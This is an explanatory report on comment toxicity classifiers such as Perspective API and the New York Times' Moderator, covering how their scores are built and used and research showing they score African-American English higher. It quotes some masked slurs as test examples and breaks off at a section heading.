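# Toxicity and civility classifiers in comment ranking, and their effects on African-American English and on speech about racism

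## What does a toxicity score measure?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, on how likely readers are to find it toxic. News sites use these classifiers on reader comments, and social platforms use them on posts and replies. Depending on the score, a site may publish a comment immediately, hold it for a moderator, move it to the bottom of the page or block it. Popular sites receive more comments than their staff can read. *Google uses AI to create troll spotting tool to clean up comments* (Sophos, 2017) lists Reuters, The Verge and USA Today among the outlets that had given up on cleaning up their comment sections by early 2017.

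The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. An API (application programming interface) lets one organisation's software send requests to another's. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and large language models are replacing it. For most of the time it has existed, researchers have asked whether it and similar programs treat some writers worse than others. Much of that research concerns people who write in African-American English and people who describe racism, including racism aimed at them.

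African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Its grammar is as regular as that of Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in most US schools, newspapers and offices. In AAE, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working right now. Speakers can leave out "is" and "are" in most places where SAE would shorten them, so "they late" is a complete sentence. Multiple negatives don't cancel out, so "nobody said nothing" means that nobody said anything. None of these forms makes a sentence ruder, so a classifier that measured only rudeness would give a polite sentence in AAE the same score as its SAE equivalent.

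### From ten opinions to one number

Perspective grew out of research on Wikipedia, whose editors argue about articles on public talk pages. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (*Ex Machina*, 2016) set out to measure how often those arguments turn into personal attacks. They had 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, too many for people to read, so they paid people, called annotators, to label a small part and trained a program to label the rest as the annotators would.

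The researchers hired annotators through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped those who did badly on test questions. At least ten people judged whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. One of the boxes for "yes" covered attacks that the comment only reported or quoted, with "Bob said Henri sucks" as the example. The study did not use that distinction, so a comment marked as quoting an attack counted the same as one marked as making an attack.

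Fewer than one in a hundred comments in a random sample were attacks, which gives a program few examples to learn from. The team therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. The added comments made up two-thirds of the final set, and about 17 percent of them were attacks.

The researchers tried two ways of turning annotators' judgments into a label. If seven of ten annotators called a comment an attack, the first method recorded the majority view that it was an attack, which discarded the three dissenting judgments, and the second recorded the fraction, 0.7. The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

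The more successful versions of the program broke each comment into short runs of characters, so that "idiot" yields "idi", "dio" and "iot", and adjusted their weights until their output came close to the annotators' labels. A misspelled word often keeps some of these runs, which helps when people disguise their swearing. The program then uses the weights to score comments that nobody has labelled. If it was trained on majority labels, the score estimates the chance that most annotators would call the comment an attack, and if it was trained on how the annotators split, the score estimates the share who would. Training on splits worked better, even for predicting the majority, and the finished classifier did about as well as the pooled judgement of three annotators.

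Either way, the score predicts how a particular group of paid crowdworkers, given particular instructions, would label the text, and annotators' own beliefs influence their labels. Wulczyn and colleagues left the commenter's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion out of their classifier's input, partly so that outsiders could test it by typing in their own sentences.

### Perspective from launch to closure

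Jigsaw released Perspective on 23 February 2017. Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, named The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as the first testers. The target had changed from personal attacks to toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

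The method stayed much the same. For *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), Rieder and Skop interviewed people who had worked on the project and read its documentation. They found that at least ten annotators rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it, and also marked features such as insults and threats. Some of the comments came from Wikipedia. Jigsaw never published the full set because, according to Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, some contributors did not want their comments to circulate. The first production models were neural networks that represented the meaning of each word as a list of numbers. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) then described a single model that processes text as characters and serves many languages. The service eventually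 covered 18 languages.

For each text, Perspective can return several scores, which Jigsaw calls attributes. The descriptions here draw on Jigsaw's own and on QCRI's *Perspective API*, a guide from the Qatar Computing Research Institute:

- toxicity, the main score, on the definition above
- severe toxicity, which reacts much less to mild cases such as friendly swearing
- insult, for insulting, inflammatory or negative comments
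- threat, for a declared intention to cause pain, injury or violence
- identity attack, for hateful or negative comments that target people because of their identity
- profanity, for swearing and obscenity

There is also a score for sexually explicit text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers that use or study the service, criticizes Jigsaw for describing each attribute in a single sentence and never explaining how it relates to toxicity as a whole. Researchers who used the service mostly kept the toxicity score and ignored the others.

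In February 2021 Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, which Hartmann and colleagues give as its peak. Publishers used it in different ways. The New York Times, for example, used it to sort comments for human moderators. In its closing notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will keep the service running until 31 December 2026 but offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement. Its stated reasons are advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area".

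### What 0.8 means

A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold above which the site acts. Talk, the Coral Project's commenting system, which many news sites adopted, came with a default threshold of 0.8. The project's *Toxic Comments* explains that a commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the revised comment still scores above the threshold, it goes to a moderator, and readers see it only if the moderator approves it.

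A false positive is an acceptable comment that scores above the threshold. In a set of slides about bias, Jigsaw gave the example of a naively trained model that scored the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. At Talk's default setting, a commenter who posted that sentence would have received a warning.

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that a classifier wrongly flags. When toxic comments are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flags are mistakes. Suppose 1,000 comments arrive and ten of them are toxic, about the proportion of attacks in the random Wikipedia sample. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the site flags about 50 of the 990 acceptable comments. Even if it catches all ten toxic ones, about five in six flags are mistakes. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more abuse through.

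According to Perspective's documentation, as copied to GitHub by a user, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. A model trained on the share of annotators who called each comment toxic ought to behave this way, at least on text like its training data. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, using tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 UK general election. Five trained annotators applied Jigsaw's definition to 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores. Where Perspective's score was about 0.7, the chance that a majority of the five called the tweet toxic was only about 0.2.

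Some of that gap may come from the judges, who were all university-educated Europeans between 18 and 30 and perhaps harder to offend than the people whose ratings trained the model. The judges also disagreed widely, with the strictest marking 103 tweets as toxic and the most lenient 12. But all five rated the tweets well below Perspective's scores.

Part of the explanation may lie in how Jigsaw scaled the output. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. Real comment sections look nothing like that, and Bayes' rule shows how much the difference can matter. Let *s* be the score, and suppose that it is an accurate probability on the half-and-half set. If the true share of toxic comments on a site is *p*, and toxic and acceptable comments there otherwise resemble those in the set, the probability that a comment with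 score *s* is toxic becomes

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one half, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.8. That probability falls to about 0.31 if one comment in ten is toxic, and to about 0.04 if one in a hundred is. The calculation is idealised, but it shows why anyone using the score needs to check it on the site in question before reading it as the share of readers who would object. The same problem distorts estimates of prevalence. A researcher who adds up raw scores to estimate how much abuse a politician receives will count many harmless messages as fractions of abusive ones. If the researcher counts only messages above a threshold, the result can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. In the UK study, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7.

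The score does not measure severity either. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the annotators miss, because the model predicts how likely people are to recognise a comment as toxic. Scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Perspective ranked the election tweets well. In a randomly chosen pair of one toxic and one non-toxic tweet from the sample, the toxic one has the higher score about 90 percent of the time. Poor calibration matters less for a site that only sorts comments than for one that blocks everything above 0.8, because sorting depends only on the order of the scores. But a classifier can rank comments well overall and still rank those by a particular group of writers badly, since a small group has little effect on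 the average.

Hartmann and colleagues also criticize how toxicity is defined, which bears directly on posts about racism. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away. The annotators' instructions, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either condition was enough. Friends swearing at each other in fun could qualify even if nobody left. A calm account of a racist assault could also qualify if an annotator thought that some readers would rather stop reading.

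The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues point to a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, so rudeness evidently keeps some readers there even though it drives others away.

Perspective also scored each text alone. It had no information about who was speaking, to whom, or in reply to what, so a slur got the same score whether it came from a bigot or from a member of the targeted group using it among friends. Most classifiers of the period had the same limitation, which Jigsaw investigated. A study on Jigsaw's *Research* page found that annotators judged a significant number of comments differently when they could see the context but that, surprisingly, giving classifiers the context did not make them more accurate.

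Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without letting users keep an earlier version, and announced changes only in an online group that, by its own account, could not cover them all. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, around 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic openings fell by 49 percent, although the text was the same. Two studies of Perspective from different years may therefore disagree because they tested different versions of the model, and after the shutdown nobody will be able to rerun either study.

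*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* is a position paper that argues for a replacement that researchers would own. It concedes that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did. The criticism does not show that rival products were any better.

### Toxic, uncivil, hateful

People often use a toxicity score as a proxy for something else, usually incivility or hate speech. The three concepts overlap but differ. "You are an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone for their race or religion. "People of that faith have no place in this country" is hate speech even though it contains no rude words, because it targets a group for a characteristic that the law or a site's rules protect. Incivility is a breach of the norms of respectful exchange, and it can be subtler than toxicity or hate speech. A senator who tells a colleague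 on air, "I wouldn't expect you to have read the bill", is being uncivil, but few annotators would call the remark toxic.

Perspective has done poorly when researchers used it to find this quieter kind. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of civility in American news and judged it inadequate for the purpose. *Incivility or invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, 2025) tested it on tweets by members of Congress that human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's best F1 in that test, at any threshold, was 0.33.

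F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil, and recall is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. F1 is low if either one is low, and a perfect classifier gets 1. A classifier gets 0.33 if two of every three flags are wrong and it misses two of every three uncivil tweets. It gets about the same if it catches nearly all the uncivil tweets but four of every five flags are wrong.

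F1 tends to fall when the category being detected is rare, and politicians write differently from people commenting on news stories, so the figure cannot be used to estimate Perspective's accuracy in a comment section. It does mean that a toxicity score, high or low, is weak evidence of whether a comment is civil.

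## How do news sites and social platforms use the scores?

Two sites can run the same classifier at the same threshold and still treat a comment differently. One might hold it until a moderator has read it, while the other publishes it immediately but shows it to fewer people. Sites use the scores in six main ways, and many combine several.

| Use | What the score changes | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
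| Automatic decision | Whether a comment appears, or disappears, without anyone reading it first | The author, if the comment never appears |
| Moderators' queue | Which comments staff read first | Staff; the author notices only a delay |
| Sorting or collapsing | Where a comment sits on the page, or whether readers must click to see it | Readers and the author, though they may not know the reason |
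| Downranking in a feed | How many people come across a post | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Warning before posting | Whether the author gets a chance to reword | Only the author |
| Reader's own filter | What that one reader sees | Only that reader |

The last column matters for judging whether a classifier treats some writers unfairly. A commenter who gets a warning knows about it and can complain, but someone whose post is demoted in a feed sees only that few people replied, which also happens to many posts that weren't demoted.

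### Moderator at The New York Times

The New York Times is the best-documented case, largely because Bassey Etim, then its community editor, gave many interviews. CNN reported in June 2017 that 14 moderators were reading about 12,000 comments a day, in the order they arrived. This covered only about a tenth of the paper's articles.

The New York Times has used software to flag abusive comments since at least 2010, according to *Reporting the Community Beat* (McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with seven of its moderators. In 2015, the newspaper announced an algorithm that would publish many comments without review, especially those from people with a good record (Poynter, 2015). On 13 June 2017, it launched Moderator, a system developed with Jigsaw that scored the text of each comment.

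According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, Jigsaw trained the system on 16 million comments that Times staff had moderated by hand over ten years. Perspective's main score predicts crowdworkers' ratings, while a model trained this way estimates whether Times staff would reject a comment for any reason. Some of their reasons have little to do with rudeness. The current rules in The New York Times' *The Comments Section* forbid incoherence and writing in capital letters, for instance. Other rules depend on the target. Etim told Digiday that commenters could call liberals in general "snowflakes" but not another commenter.

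Moderator gave each comment a "summary score" out of 100. The BBC's *Google AI polices newspaper comments* quotes Etim as saying that the score was based on the comment's potential for obscenity, its toxicity and the likelihood that moderators would reject it. Moderators saw the comments as dots on a histogram, with likely approvals grouped at one end and likely rejections at the other.

The histogram let moderators approve comments in bulk. A moderator picked a cut-off and read the riskiest comments below it. In an example from Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017), the moderator checks comments that score between 17 and 20. If the scores for those look right, the team can automatically approve everything from 0 to 20, since lower-scoring comments should be even safer. The team could choose a different cut-off for each section of the paper or keep a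 section entirely manual.

Etim wanted to raise the cut-offs slowly. In *How The New York Times is Building Thoughtful Comment Sections*, a November 2018 interview on the Community Signal podcast, he described starting at 10 percent on business stories, watching the results for a while, and then trying 20 and 25 percent. Business stories suited this approach because moderators might spend hours reviewing the comments only to approve 95 percent of them.

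### What the 2017 test measured

In The Verge's *Alphabet is helping The New York Times automatically flag offensive comments*, Etim gave the example of one day in May 2017 when readers submitted more than 8,300 comments to the Times's opinion section. If Moderator had approved every comment with a score of 10 percent or lower, it would have published about 1,500 of them. Human moderators would have flagged 22 of those, or about 1.5 percent. The Verge's reporter thought people might have made nearly as many mistakes. By then the Times was already approving about 20 percent of its comments automatically.

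The example covers one section on one day, and it counts only the unacceptable comments that got low scores, which were few. It does not count acceptable comments that got high scores, the mistake that would hurt a writer whose dialect or subject the model misreads. Roughly 6,800 comments would still have gone to the moderators, and Etim did not say how many of those they approved.

In *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, Rajadesingan (2026) scored 120,000 published comments on New York Times articles about social issues such as abortion and gun rights. The scores came from Jigsaw's public classifiers, which were trained on the Times's labels but may differ from the ones the Times used internally. A site that rejected every comment scoring above 0.5 for likelihood of rejection would have rejected about 27 percent of the sample, all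 of which the Times had published. Only 2 or 3 percent scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so the choice of score matters as much as the choice of threshold.

The Times let software approve comments but not reject them. In the 2018 interview, Etim said that "only humans handle rejections" because of the risk of bias. Much of the online text that mentions a disadvantaged group is abusive, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a bad sign, even when the writer belongs to the group. Etim illustrated this with invented figures, which he called a huge simplification: "I am a man" might have a 98 percent chance of approval, "I am a woman" 90 percent and "I am a black woman" 82 percent. He said a company that ran such a model without trained people would be silencing certain voices and blaming the software.

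Leaving rejection to human moderators limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose Etim's figures were real and the Times approved every comment with a 10 percent or lower chance of rejection. The first two comments would appear immediately. The third would wait for a moderator, who would presumably approve it, so it would appear later than the others.

### The queue and the page

Moderator's summary score ordered the moderators' queue. None of these accounts describes it as ordering the comments that readers saw.

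Reports disagree about which comments moderators read first. Etim told Poynter in 2017 that his team was "prioritizing comments based on the analytic likelihood that they will be approved", and the BBC reported that moderators could check low-scoring comments first to get them online sooner. The Verge reported that a ranked list would point moderators to the most controversial comments first. Both may be right, since a team that approves the safest comments in bulk then has the difficult ones left to read. Etim said in 2018 that he wanted his staff to spend their time on those difficult comments.

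McInnis and colleagues recorded the New York Times's public comment panel as it stood in April 2021. It had a tab for all comments, a Reader Picks tab sorted from most to least recommended, and an NYT Picks tab for comments chosen by staff. Moderators could filter by predicted toxicity in their own software, but the researchers list no such control for readers. The newspaper's current help page describes Reader Picks and NYT Picks in the same way.

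The score could still have affected a comment's position indirectly. The Times usually closes a discussion about 24 hours after opening it, so a comment that waits for a moderator has less time to collect recommendations than one that appears in the first hour. A high score may well have kept some comments from getting near the top of Reader Picks. This is an inference from the design, and the size of any effect is unknown.

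### More articles open to comment

The Times presented Moderator as a way to open comments on more articles. It planned to go from 10 percent to 25 percent immediately and to 80 percent by the end of 2017. Etim told Poynter that the remaining 20 percent would mostly be stories the paper would have kept closed to comments anyway, such as breaking news where readers might speculate about a culprit, or obituaries of notorious people.

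Jigsaw reported in *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* (Adams, 2018) that the Times had tripled the number of articles open to comment and now allowed comments on all the top stories on its homepage. McInnis and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the Times had enabled comments on almost all its articles in 2017.

Rajadesingan's data do not support that stronger claim. The study covers 79,824 articles from 24 months, half before the change and half after, and only 24 percent had a comment section. After adjusting for differences such as length and position in the print edition, Rajadesingan estimates that the share with comments rose from 12 to 27 percent for articles on social issues and from 9 to 25 percent for other articles. The number of open articles roughly tripled, but the share remained far below the 80 percent target. The newspaper still says on its help page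 that "staffing constraints" keep it from opening every article.

The sections that gained the most included Crosswords & Games, Real Estate, Automobiles, Movies and Theater. Rajadesingan suggests that comments on social issues still take a lot of staff time, partly because they need fact-checking and partly because classifiers handle subjects like race and gender poorly. If so, the software helped least with the discussions where people are most likely to describe racism.

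Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor, had told the BBC that the system was "likely to restrict forthright debates". The published comments show little sign of this. On articles about social issues, the share of comments that the classifiers marked as inflammatory fell from 30.5 to 29.4 percent, and no measure of quality changed by more than about 1.2 percentage points. But Rajadesingan had only the comments the Times published, so these averages might not have changed even if, for example, moderators had begun rejecting more comments by Black readers.

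People who already commented often gained most from the extra comment sections. They commented on an average of 11.5 articles a month, up from 9.3, while the averages for less active groups did not change significantly. Rajadesingan had no comparable newspaper without Moderator as a control, and the Times was also gaining subscribers quickly, so the software may not have caused any of these changes.

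### Warning the author

A warning lets people reconsider a comment before anyone else sees it. In late 2018, Etim still described warnings as an idea the Times was considering, with no date set. Other sites had already adopted them.

Coral scores a comment again after the author rewrites it. In the demonstration on The Coral Project's site, someone puts full stops inside a swear word to fool the software, which still sends the comment to a moderator. Coral also gives every comment a toxicity score that only moderators can see, which helps them choose a threshold for their site.

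Coral began as a project of Mozilla and two newspapers, and Vox Media took it over in 2019. Vox's technology site, The Verge, later moved its comments to Coral, as Sottek announced in *We have a new Verge comment system!* The move is only weak evidence that The Verge scores its readers' comments for toxicity, because Coral's toxicity check is optional.

Discourse, a company that makes forum software, recommends that forums using its Perspective plugin start warning authors when a post scores about 0.85 and alerting moderators at about 0.9. The lower threshold for warnings makes sense because an author can ignore a mistaken warning and post anyway. The plugin can use the severe toxicity score instead, which suits forums whose members swear affectionately. Administrators can also have it scan private messages, in which case moderators receive the text of any message that scores too high.

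Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, introduced a "Kindness Reminder" in 2019. VICE reports that the company later added an "anti-racism notification", which appears when someone writes certain phrases, such as "All Lives Matter". The user can still post, according to the company's announcement. Because it responds to specific phrases, the notification as described doesn't need a general toxicity score. It also doesn't help people whose posts are removed by the site's volunteer moderators. According to VICE, some of these moderators had regularly removed posts that supported Black Lives Matter protests.

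Warnings don't require machine learning. Patrick O'Keefe, who hosts Community Signal and has run forums for years, once had a programmer change his word filter so that it showed people the forbidden words in their posts and let them edit. He estimated that his moderators then had to remove about 95 percent fewer posts for profanity. Results with classifiers have been more modest. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for many publishers, tested warnings that used Perspective and reported in 2020 that about a third of the people who received one edited their comment.

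The South African news site Daily Maverick combines an automated warning with judgments from readers. Its tools check each comment first, and if they find something that breaks the guidelines, such as hate speech, the commenter has to reword it before continuing. The commenter must then review three comments by other people and mark each one as "Looks Good", "Not Civil" or "Mis/Disinformation". Their own comment enters the moderation system only after they finish these reviews. One commenter's idea of civility can therefore count against another's comment, much as annotators' ideas of civility did when Jigsaw was training Perspective.

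### Replies, feeds and readers' own filters

Large platforms have more reason than newspapers to rank comments instead of removing them, because they publish comments before reviewing them and much of what people dislike breaks no rule. They have disclosed their general policy more readily than the details.

In May 2018 Twitter, now X, announced that it would move some replies lower in a conversation and put them behind a "Show more replies" button. It described signals about how accounts behaved, such as whether the owner had confirmed an email address and whether the account kept mentioning people who didn't follow it. The announcement is therefore not evidence that Twitter used a toxicity score to demote replies. Better evidence that the company scored text came in 2023, when it published part of its recommendation code. The accompanying notes list a model for detecting toxic tweets and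 explain that toxic content, such as insults, does not violate the platform's terms. Because the model detects content that the rules allow, its purpose was probably ranking or filtering. The model's existence doesn't show how far a high score lowered a particular reply.

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook would also reduce the distribution of "borderline content", meaning posts that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. To do this, the company needs classifiers that estimate how close a post comes. A post can be borderline because it is sensational or sexually suggestive, so this measure only partly overlaps with toxicity.

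YouTube says channel owners can have its software hold potentially inappropriate comments for review, and that since 2020 it has warned some people before they post a comment that may be offensive. Neither feature ranks comments. Likes and replies could put a polite comment above a rude one, so that order alone doesn't show that YouTube scored them for civility.

Outside researchers studying demotion can send a sentence to a public classifier and record its score, but they usually can't see whether a platform acted on a score of its own. People who suspect that a platform has hidden their posts about racism often can't tell either, because a drop in views has several possible explanations.

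Filters that readers set themselves are the easiest to observe and seem to be the rarest. In 2019 Jigsaw released Tune, an experimental browser extension with a dial that let people choose how much toxicity they saw in comments on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. Each person's setting changed only what that person saw. Coral gives readers simpler controls, including muting other users and sorting comments by popularity, according to IRCAI's *Coral*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools.

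### What replaces Perspective

Sites that built any of these features on Perspective need another source of scores before Perspective closes. In February, Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas. Its closing notice mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective but doesn't recommend one.

Publishers have said little publicly about what they are moving to. The Times says on its help page that it uses "the assistance of technology" in judging whether comments meet its guidelines, but it doesn't name a supplier. It is unclear whether the paper still uses the models it developed with Jigsaw, and whether those models depend on the service that is closing. Daily Maverick describes its software only as "automated moderation tools".

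When a forum owner asked on the support page for Discourse's Perspective plugin whether to switch to a general language model, Discourse said yes. Its customers were already using a feature called "Triage by Persona", in which a language model sorts posts according to instructions written by the forum's administrators. According to a reply on the page, the feature can do everything the Perspective plugin did, with more room for each community's own standards. One forum owner had found an older Google model, Gemini Flash 2.0, inadequate and was advised to try a newer version.

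The change gives administrators more control over what counts as a problem. For example, a forum for Black readers could tell the model not to flag reclaimed slurs, which a Perspective user could only approximate by raising the threshold for everyone. The change also makes results harder to compare, because forums with different instructions or models may get different decisions on the same sentence, whereas Perspective gave all customers the same toxicity score for a sentence sent on the same day.

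## Do the classifiers score African-American English as more toxic?

On average, they do. In tests on tweets, classifiers have given AAE higher toxicity scores than SAE, or labelled it offensive or abusive more often. The gap ranges from large to barely detectable, depending on the classifier and the text. Part of it comes from swearing and the in-group use of slurs. Nearly all of these studies use tweets, so there is much less evidence about comments on news sites.

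### One message in two dialects

The most direct test is to write the same message in both dialects and compare the scores. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran this test on Perspective in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used sentences based on a 1998 study by Arthur Spears, who reports that AAE speakers do not find them offensive. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested more pairs in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. The first two rows below come from the 2019 study and the last two from the 2024 study.

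| AAE | Perspective score | SAE | Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw his ass yesterday. | 0.95 | I saw him yesterday. | 0.06 |
| Wussup, n*gga! | 0.90 | What's up, bro! | 0.07 |
| All my n*ggas on the porch and neva ina house | 0.79 | All my friends on the porch and never in the house | 0.24 |
| Cant fuhgit you | 0.24 | I can't forget you | 0.04 |

In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". At its default threshold of 0.8, Talk would have warned the writers of the first two AAE sentences. The third scored just below the threshold, and all the SAE versions scored well below it.

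The first three AAE sentences contain a word that many SAE speakers consider offensive. "Cant fuhgit you" does not, so its higher score must come from the spelling or the missing "I". A site would rarely act on a score of 0.24, but Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, gave the same sentence 0.76 and its SAE equivalent 0.03.

Researchers picked these pairs to illustrate a problem, so the pairs cannot show how common it is. Measuring that requires a large sample of ordinary writing and a way to identify which of it is in AAE.

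### How a tweet gets labelled as AAE

Twitter does not record its users' race or dialect, so most of the large studies rely on a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains how the model works. Blodgett and colleagues collected tweets tagged with a US location and looked up the racial make-up of the small census area each one came from. They then found words associated with non-Hispanic Black, non-Hispanic white, Hispanic and Asian residents. The model uses these words to estimate how much of a tweet's language is associated with each group. The public collection contains 59.2 million tweets.

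Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE if its Black-associated share is at least 0.8. Blodgett and colleagues checked that such tweets contain the spellings, pronunciations and grammar that linguists have documented in AAE. The comparison tweets have an equally high white-associated share. Studies often call them Standard American English (SAE), although they include plenty of slang and swearing.

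One problem is that the model works from words, and short tweets contain few of them. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) prints a tweet from the collection that, in its cleaned-up form, reads only "Smh", short for "shaking my head". The model puts its Black-associated share at 0.90. Another tweet it prints contains "Roll Tide Roll!!!", a chant of University of Alabama football fans, and has a white-associated share of 0.975, which reflects who supports the team more than anyone's dialect.

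The model also predicts a writer's race poorly. The AAE sample excludes African Americans who tweet in SAE and can include white users who imitate AAE. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's AAE estimates and the race that Twitter users reported in a survey, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

The most serious problem for toxicity research is that the same word can affect both a tweet's AAE estimate and its toxicity score. A swear word that is more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods raises both. A sample selected by AAE estimate may therefore contain more swearing than AAE speakers' tweets usually do. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could have exaggerated the differences they found.

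### Sap and colleagues: labels, classifiers and Perspective

Sap and colleagues first examined the labels that classifiers learn from, using two public datasets that other researchers had built with crowdworkers. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

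In both the Davidson and Founta datasets, annotators objected more often to tweets that the dialect model rated as likely AAE. The AAE estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and at 0.36 with "abusive" in Founta. Correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" in Founta and slightly below zero for "hate speech" in Davidson. Annotators evidently tended to see AAE as coarse more than as hateful. Both datasets contain extra tweets with terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary, so these figures do not represent Twitter as a whole.

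To check whether a single word was responsible for the correlations, the researchers recalculated them for each word in the vocabulary after removing all tweets containing that word. Nearly all the correlations persisted. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta dataset, where the correlation dropped from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained "n*gga" or "n*ggas".

The researchers then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had set aside. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly labelled 46 percent of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9 percent of the inoffensive white-associated ones. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset wrongly labelled 26 percent of the non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of the non-abusive white-associated ones.

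This did not show in overall accuracy. The Davidson classifier was right about 94 percent of the AAE tweets and only 88 percent of the white-associated ones. The annotators can have labeled at most about one in eight of the AAE tweets inoffensive, because otherwise misjudging 46 percent of the inoffensive ones would have produced more errors overall. The 46 percent figure therefore comes from a small part of the test data, and it also depends on labels that may be unfair to AAE.

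The classifiers made the opposite error more often with white-associated tweets, labeling harmful ones as harmless. Among tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the Founta classifier labeled 30.5 percent of the white-associated ones as harmless, compared with 4.2 percent of those in AAE.

Next, the researchers ran both classifiers on two collections of tweets without toxicity labels. On Blodgett's tweets, the Davidson classifier gave AAE an average 39 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 19 percent for white-associated language. The Founta classifier's average probabilities for "abusive" were 25 and 11 percent, respectively.

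The other collection came from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The averages for "offensive" were 20 percent for African American users and 13.5 percent for white users, and for "abusive" they were 10.8 and 7.4 percent. The gap is narrower here, as expected when many African Americans tweet partly or entirely in SAE. But this comparison doesn't depend on the dialect model, which makes it the study's best evidence that Black users, and not just tweets with certain words, get higher scores. It does depend on the assumption, which the researchers state but did not test, that tweets are equally toxic on average whoever writes them.

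These classifiers were built for research, and no site is known to have used them. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* argues from the make-up of Perspective's training data that Perspective is biased against Black speech, but checking that claim requires testing Perspective's own scores. Sap and colleagues ran such a test in December 2018 and reported it in an appendix.

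Perspective's toxicity score correlated with the AAE estimate at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, both of which are labelled. In random tweets from the other two collections, the correlations were tiny, at 0.056 with AAE and 0.042 with self-reported African-American race. Both were statistically significant, but with so many tweets even tiny correlations usually are.

A correlation can understate the difference between two groups when one of them is small. If *r* is the correlation and *q* is the smaller group's share of the tweets, the difference between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is

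*r* / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

African Americans made up 9 percent of the survey participants. If they also wrote 9 percent of the tweets, a correlation of 0.042 means that their tweets scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. That difference is small, but it could be larger among the highest scores, which are the ones that lead a site to act.

The study's best-known finding, that AAE tweets were "up to two times more likely to be labelled as offensive", applies to classifiers the researchers trained themselves. They also tested Perspective and found a difference in the same direction, but it was much smaller on ordinary tweets.

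### Telling annotators who wrote the tweet

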